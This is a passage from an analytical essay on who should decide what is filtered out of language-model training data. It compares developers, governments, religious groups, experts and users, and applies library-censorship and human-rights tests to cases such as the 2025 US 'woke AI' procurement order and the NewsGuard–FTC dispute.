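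Filtering that slightly changes the balance of opinions removes no facts that outsiders could ask the model about. The model can still state every argument, and only its tone or confidence shifts. Ordinary corpora also vary too much to provide a baseline. The four pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied contained between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A developer could remove a third of the left-leaning documents from the corpus with the highest ratio, and its ratio would still fall within that range.

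## Who has the right to decide what is left out

When outsiders cannot detect a filter, they have to trust whoever chose it. Developers, governments, religious communities, experts and users each have some claim to make that choice. A person may have the right to choose for themselves, or for a group that has accepted their authority, but not for everyone. The hardest cases are decisions that affect millions of people who had no part in them.

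### Five possible deciders

Developers pay for the model and have to select its training text, much as editors choose what goes into newspapers and anthologies. Anyone who dislikes the result can use another model. Ball and Hackemann note that the US First Amendment may partly protect even companies that manipulate their own AI systems. But users can't object to a slant they don't know about. Chatbot users get private answers and rarely see the text behind them, so a slant is harder for them to notice than for newspaper readers, who can compare rival front pages. They may also have few alternatives, because a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, train most of the leading models.

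An elected government can argue that voters can remove it, while nobody voted for the heads of AI companies. Courts can also review its laws, which apply equally to all developers. But every government has an interest in hiding its failures. Voters cannot punish a failure they never hear about, so a government that filters out criticism weakens the elections that gave it authority. China's leaders do not face competitive national elections, so they cannot claim this kind of democratic mandate.

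A religious community has authority over its own teaching, though not over factual questions such as whether a vaccine works. The Church would probably select texts for a Catholic model better than an outsider would. But members of a community also disagree with each other, and anyone who leaves dissenting Catholics out of a Catholic corpus takes a side in such a disagreement.

Experts know things that most people don't, and nobody has time to check everything. A paediatrician, for example, can judge a page about measles far better than most parents can. But experts are sometimes wrong, and a filter based on their views removes the text that might correct them. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. A filter that enforced this consensus would have removed the papers in which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that bacteria caused most ulcers,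 work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Users live with the results, and adults can usually decide for themselves what to read. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian version of this argument, based on the observation that nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word. On this view, even jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) are a kind of insurance against censorship, much as people in repressive countries use private networks to reach blocked websites. But a jailbreak can only unlock what the model has learned, so it cannot recover text that was missing from the corpus. Users also cannot each have their own corpus, because a developer trains one base model for all of them. And they would struggle to judge the value of text they have never seen.

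### Selecting books and censoring them

Librarians faced a similar problem long before AI. In a 1953 essay, the American librarian Lester Asheim asked how a library that declines to buy a book differs from a censor who bans it, since the reader goes without the book either way. Pinnell-Stevens, in *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace*, calls the essay the definitive statement on the subject.

In *Not Censorship But Selection*, Asheim argues that librarians differ from censors in how they apply their standards. A librarian looks for reasons to keep a book, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it. Both appeal to standards such as literary quality, the author's sincerity and the likely effect on readers, so the standards alone don't distinguish them. Nor does the fact that a librarian controls only one library, because in a small town that library may be the only source of books.

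A selector judges the whole work by its content, while a censor may condemn it for a few words or for the author's politics, religion or private life. Selectors also trust readers to think for themselves, but censors try to protect them from what they might read.

By this test, Google's team used a censor's method in the C4 filter, which removed a whole page for one listed word, even though the team was not trying to suppress an opinion. The biology filter that checked flagged documents as a whole was closer to selection, although it was still meant to find text to reject.

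Asheim also counts it as censorship when librarians reject a book to avoid trouble. He does not hold them responsible for exclusions the law requires, but he calls a national legal ban censorship in its purest form. A Chinese developer that removes what the law requires is therefore carrying out the state's censorship. If it removes more than that because it fears the regulator, it is also responsible for censorship of its own.

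The difference between keeping and rejecting is harder to see in software than in a library. A program that keeps only pages scoring at least 0.7 produces the same corpus as one that removes every page scoring below 0.7. To apply Asheim's test, one has to ask what raises a page's score and why someone chose to score pages that way.

### A test for misuse

Ball and Hackemann start from the fact that every method of shaping a model suppresses or changes some of its output, so suppression alone cannot count as misuse. They accept that societies disagree about cases such as hate speech. But they identify two kinds of control that they consider misuse under even the strictest definition:

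- control that violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information
- control that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see the decisions or challenge them

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to seek and receive information, but Article 29 allows laws to limit rights for purposes such as public order in a democratic society. A ban on instructions for making bombs can fit within those limits, but a ban on criticising the ruling party is very hard to defend. These articles set a minimum standard, so a filter could meet it and still be unfair.

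The table applies both tests to three kinds of filter, with two examples of each. The verdicts are inferences, since Asheim was writing about books, and Ball and Hackemann do not analyze these examples.

| Filter | Asheim | Ball and Hackemann |
|---|---|---|
| Declared religious model, with texts chosen for what they teach about the faith | Selection | Not misuse |
| Declared religious model, with texts removed because they might cause doubt | Censorship | Not misuse if people choose it freely |
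| State mandate to remove criticism of the ruling party | Censorship | Misuse |
| State mandate to remove instructions for making weapons | Censorship | Probably not misuse |
| Undisclosed filter in a general model, removing criticism of the developer | Censorship | Misuse |
| Undisclosed filter in a general model, removing conspiracy theories to protect users | Censorship | Unclear |

The tests conflict because Asheim asks why someone excluded a text, while Ball and Hackemann ask whose rights and interests the exclusion harms. A believer who knowingly chooses a model without atheist arguments loses little, since almost any other chatbot can supply them. If a school made its pupils use that model, Ball and Hackemann's test might give a different answer.

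Asheim's distinction is less useful for weapons. A legal ban counts as censorship under it, but it gives no way to decide when such a ban is worth having.

The conspiracy filter is the most difficult case. Its developer wants to protect users from what they read, which Asheim considers a censor's motive. The filter may benefit users more than the company, so it does not clearly meet Ball and Hackemann's second condition. Users still cannot see it or challenge it, however. Asheim also says stated motives have to be checked against actions, and nobody outside the company can do that if the filter is secret.

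### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

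A government has good reason to avoid a tool that secretly favours one political side. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in images. It does not regulate private sales, and vendors can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

But the only dogma the order names, DEI, belongs to one side of American politics. The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an official asks a model whether past housing discrimination still affects family wealth. A truthful answer would have to include research that finds lasting effects, but the vendor might worry that this would count as DEI. An agency that cancels a contract because the vendor broke the order's principles can charge the vendor for removing the model.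 A later president could also keep the rest of the order's wording and name a different dogma.

The order does not specify what text developers should train on. Its rule against built-in judgements covers only intentional ones, so it may not apply to a political lean that a model picked up from an ordinary web crawl. But deleting left-leaning pages to correct that lean would be intentional, so a developer who did this without telling users might break the rule while trying to comply with it.

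### What federal buyers ask about training data

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. His memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the guidance reads more like rules for high-risk contracts than the politically charged order did.

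Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report answers that violate the principles, and a summary document about the model, system or data. This document often describes the training process. Agencies may also ask about training done outside the United States, changes made to comply with any other government's rules, and steps in pretraining or post-training that affect factual accuracy.

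An agency could use these questions to learn about a filter. A developer that removed websites it considered unreliable would presumably have to describe this as a step affecting accuracy, and one that filtered its corpus under China's standards would have to mention that too. But agencies do not have to ask these additional questions, and the memo does not require them to publish the answers. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless the White House extends it.

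The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its purchasing staff, contains a contract clause that covers training data. Under the clause, vendors promise that they used reasonable methods to promote factual answers, including "curated data sources". They must also describe the training data's characteristics where they can reasonably know them, and give notice of certain changes to its sources. The clause does not specify who should curate the data or by what criteria.

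This clause also defines neutrality more broadly than the order does. By default, a model must not systematically favour or disfavour any political party, ideology or "viewpoint". Taken literally, this conflicts with the requirement for factual answers, because correctly stating that the planet is warming disfavours the viewpoint that it is not.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, drafted its own AI contract clause. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* describes a version that required vendors to develop and monitor models in line with the "unbiased AI principles". CGP (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that companies building on someone else's model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft,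 according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

The GSA then softened the clause. As Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the version that took effect on 19 October 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to give factual answers. The government may still test it for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. The clause stays in place until the GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking.

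The Pentagon has kept the original principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo that states that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and provides template contract language that purchasing staff can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The order therefore remains in force, but what a vendor must promise depends on the agency buying.

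Under Asheim's test, an agency choosing models for its own staff resembles a library choosing its stock, but the order starts from an ideology to keep out, which is closer to a censor's approach. The order's effect on other users depends largely on whether developers make a separate version for the government. Ball and Hackemann warn that a company may apply the strictest government's rules to all its users because separate versions cost more. There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has changed its pretraining corpus because of the order.

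### The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings

The US government is also in conflict with NewsGuard, the news-rating company that tested chatbots with NPR. NewsGuard sells its ratings to advertisers and others. A developer could use these ratings to filter training data by removing every site below a certain score. It is unclear whether any developer has done this with a pretraining corpus, but the dispute is about who may make such judgements and how much influence they should have.

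Newsmax, a conservative news channel, objected to its rating from NewsGuard. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn't Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly sides with NewsGuard, links that complaint to later action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. The FTC investigated NewsGuard and attached a condition to the merger of two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic. NewsGuard argues that the condition keeps the merged company from using its ratings, and has sued.

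The best argument for the FTC is that if advertising agencies agree to avoid the same outlets, an outlet with a low rating can lose most of its advertising at once, whether or not the rating is fair. In April 2026, the FTC and several states took action against what they called collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026).

NewsGuard defends its ratings as free speech. Its lawyer told appeals judges on 6 October 2026 that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). NewsGuard wants the court to stop the FTC from enforcing a condition of the Omnicom-IPG merger. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked the lawyer what harm the FTC's actions had caused, so they might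 decide the appeal on that point without settling the free speech question. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Both arguments also apply to training data. A private company is free to publish its opinion of a website, and a developer is free to rely on that opinion. A government that punishes the company for its ratings is trying to control which judgements of reliability people can use. But a rating has far more power if every developer relies on it.

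Suppose five developers remove every site that a rating firm classes as unreliable, and each firm wrongly classes 2 percent of reliable sites that way. If all five developers use the same firm, a given reliable site has a 2 percent chance of being removed from all five corpora. If each uses a different firm and the firms' mistakes are independent, the chance falls to about 3 in a billion. Real firms would share some mistakes, so using several would help less than this, but it would still reduce the damage any one firm could do.

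By Asheim's test, such a filter also works like a censor, because it judges an article by its publisher and not by its content.

### Asking religious leaders

Some developers have sought moral advice from religious leaders. ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) reports that Anthropic has met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to meet the Vatican, and Microsoft has also approached religious groups.

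Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended an Anthropic meeting with Christians from several denominations. Staff explained their models in plain language, and the visitors then gave feedback. The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for reading lessons. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the company engaged with religion.

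These meetings give religious people influence over developers but no power to decide. Anthropic can reject their advice. It has not listed the traditions it consulted, so outsiders cannot tell whose views it has yet to hear. Sullivan's account covers moral questions about AI but does not mention what to leave out of training data.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the idea that developers can extract a set of moral principles from religion. Scholars have long argued that religion also consists of the messy, practical ways people live. Keane says treating religion as a "rule book" suits faiths based on scripture, chiefly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. This approach can distort traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

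If Keane is right, a developer cannot represent a religion by keeping only its scriptures and official teachings. Much of the religion would be in accounts of funerals, recipes for festivals and family arguments about marriage. Such writing is often informal and personal, and the rebuilt GPT-3 quality filter gave lower scores to articles that used "I" or "you".

OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. An average may not match anyone's view. If half of a group thinks eating pork is forbidden and the other half sees nothing wrong with it, the average view is that it is slightly wrong, which nobody in the group believes. Someone also has to choose the weights. Weighting by population would give Sikhs less than half a percent of the total, and weighting by amount of text would favour whoever publishes most online.

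### Many partisan models or one broad model

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any single model can be neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality would look like. They want many models to compete, as newspapers do, and borrow the phrase "Neutrality Through Diversity" from Fisher and colleagues.

Users of openly partisan models know roughly what they are getting. No single developer's choices affect everyone, and users can notice an omission when a rival model includes the missing material. But this requires users to consult more than one model, and many will choose one that agrees with them, which is why Dennis Petri refused to help build a conservative chatbot.

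A model that represents many views can introduce people to disagreements they were not looking for. If a user asks whether forgiveness is a duty, the model can give Christian, Buddhist and secular answers and explain where they differ. Its developer still has to decide which views to include and how much space to give them. Equal space may suit a question about the afterlife, but giving opponents of vaccination equal space on whether vaccines work would misrepresent the evidence. A model that most people relied on would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to influence them.

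Users can have less choice than it seems from the number of chatbots. Many of the religious and health chatbots described earlier run on other companies' general models. If 20 partisan chatbots ran on two base models, users could choose among 20 styles of post-training but only two decisions about what to leave out of pretraining.

Builders have a reason to keep the pretraining corpus broad and shape a model's outlook later. They can train a model that has learned many views to express one of them, but they have to supply new text to add a view that the corpus lacked. A broad base model can therefore be the starting point for both a model that represents many views and various partisan ones. This approach will not satisfy a community that wants unwelcome text kept out altogether.

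### What disclosure, reasons, appeal and choice add

When a company discloses a filter, people learn that it exists and what it removes. A disclosed filter can still be very unfair, but outsiders can check it, as they did with C4's word list, and it is much easier for people to challenge the decision or choose a different model.

If developers also give reasons for what they remove, people can hold them to the standards they state. For example, if a company says it removed anti-vaccination pages because they endanger health, critics can ask why it kept pages selling useless cancer cures. Critics can't make that kind of check if the company says only that it "filtered for quality."

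An appeal can correct mistakes, including those that harm people who never use the model. A support group for gay teenagers might want to challenge a word list that treated its website as pornography. The developer could restore the site in the next corpus and make it available through retrieval in the meantime, but the current model would already have finished pretraining without it.

Appeals about single pages would be unmanageable, because a filter set at the middle threshold in the earlier example would wrongly remove 19.8 million of a billion documents. Appeals against a rule or the removal of a whole website would be more practical.

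Being able to choose another model lets people act on an objection without persuading the developer. Ball and Hackemann point out that even full information about a model is of little use without an alternative. But choice does little for pupils, employees and civil servants, who often have to use a chatbot that someone else picked, so they have a greater need for a way to appeal.

A filter needs more of these safeguards when it affects more people and when they cannot easily avoid it. A church that names its sources and serves people seeking its teaching may need little beyond disclosure. A company whose general model has hundreds of millions of users should also give reasons and hear appeals. A state that imposes the same filter on every model leaves citizens little choice, so they depend on clear rules and independent courts. China's standards do not require companies to tell the public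 what they removed, so citizens there have little basis for an appeal.
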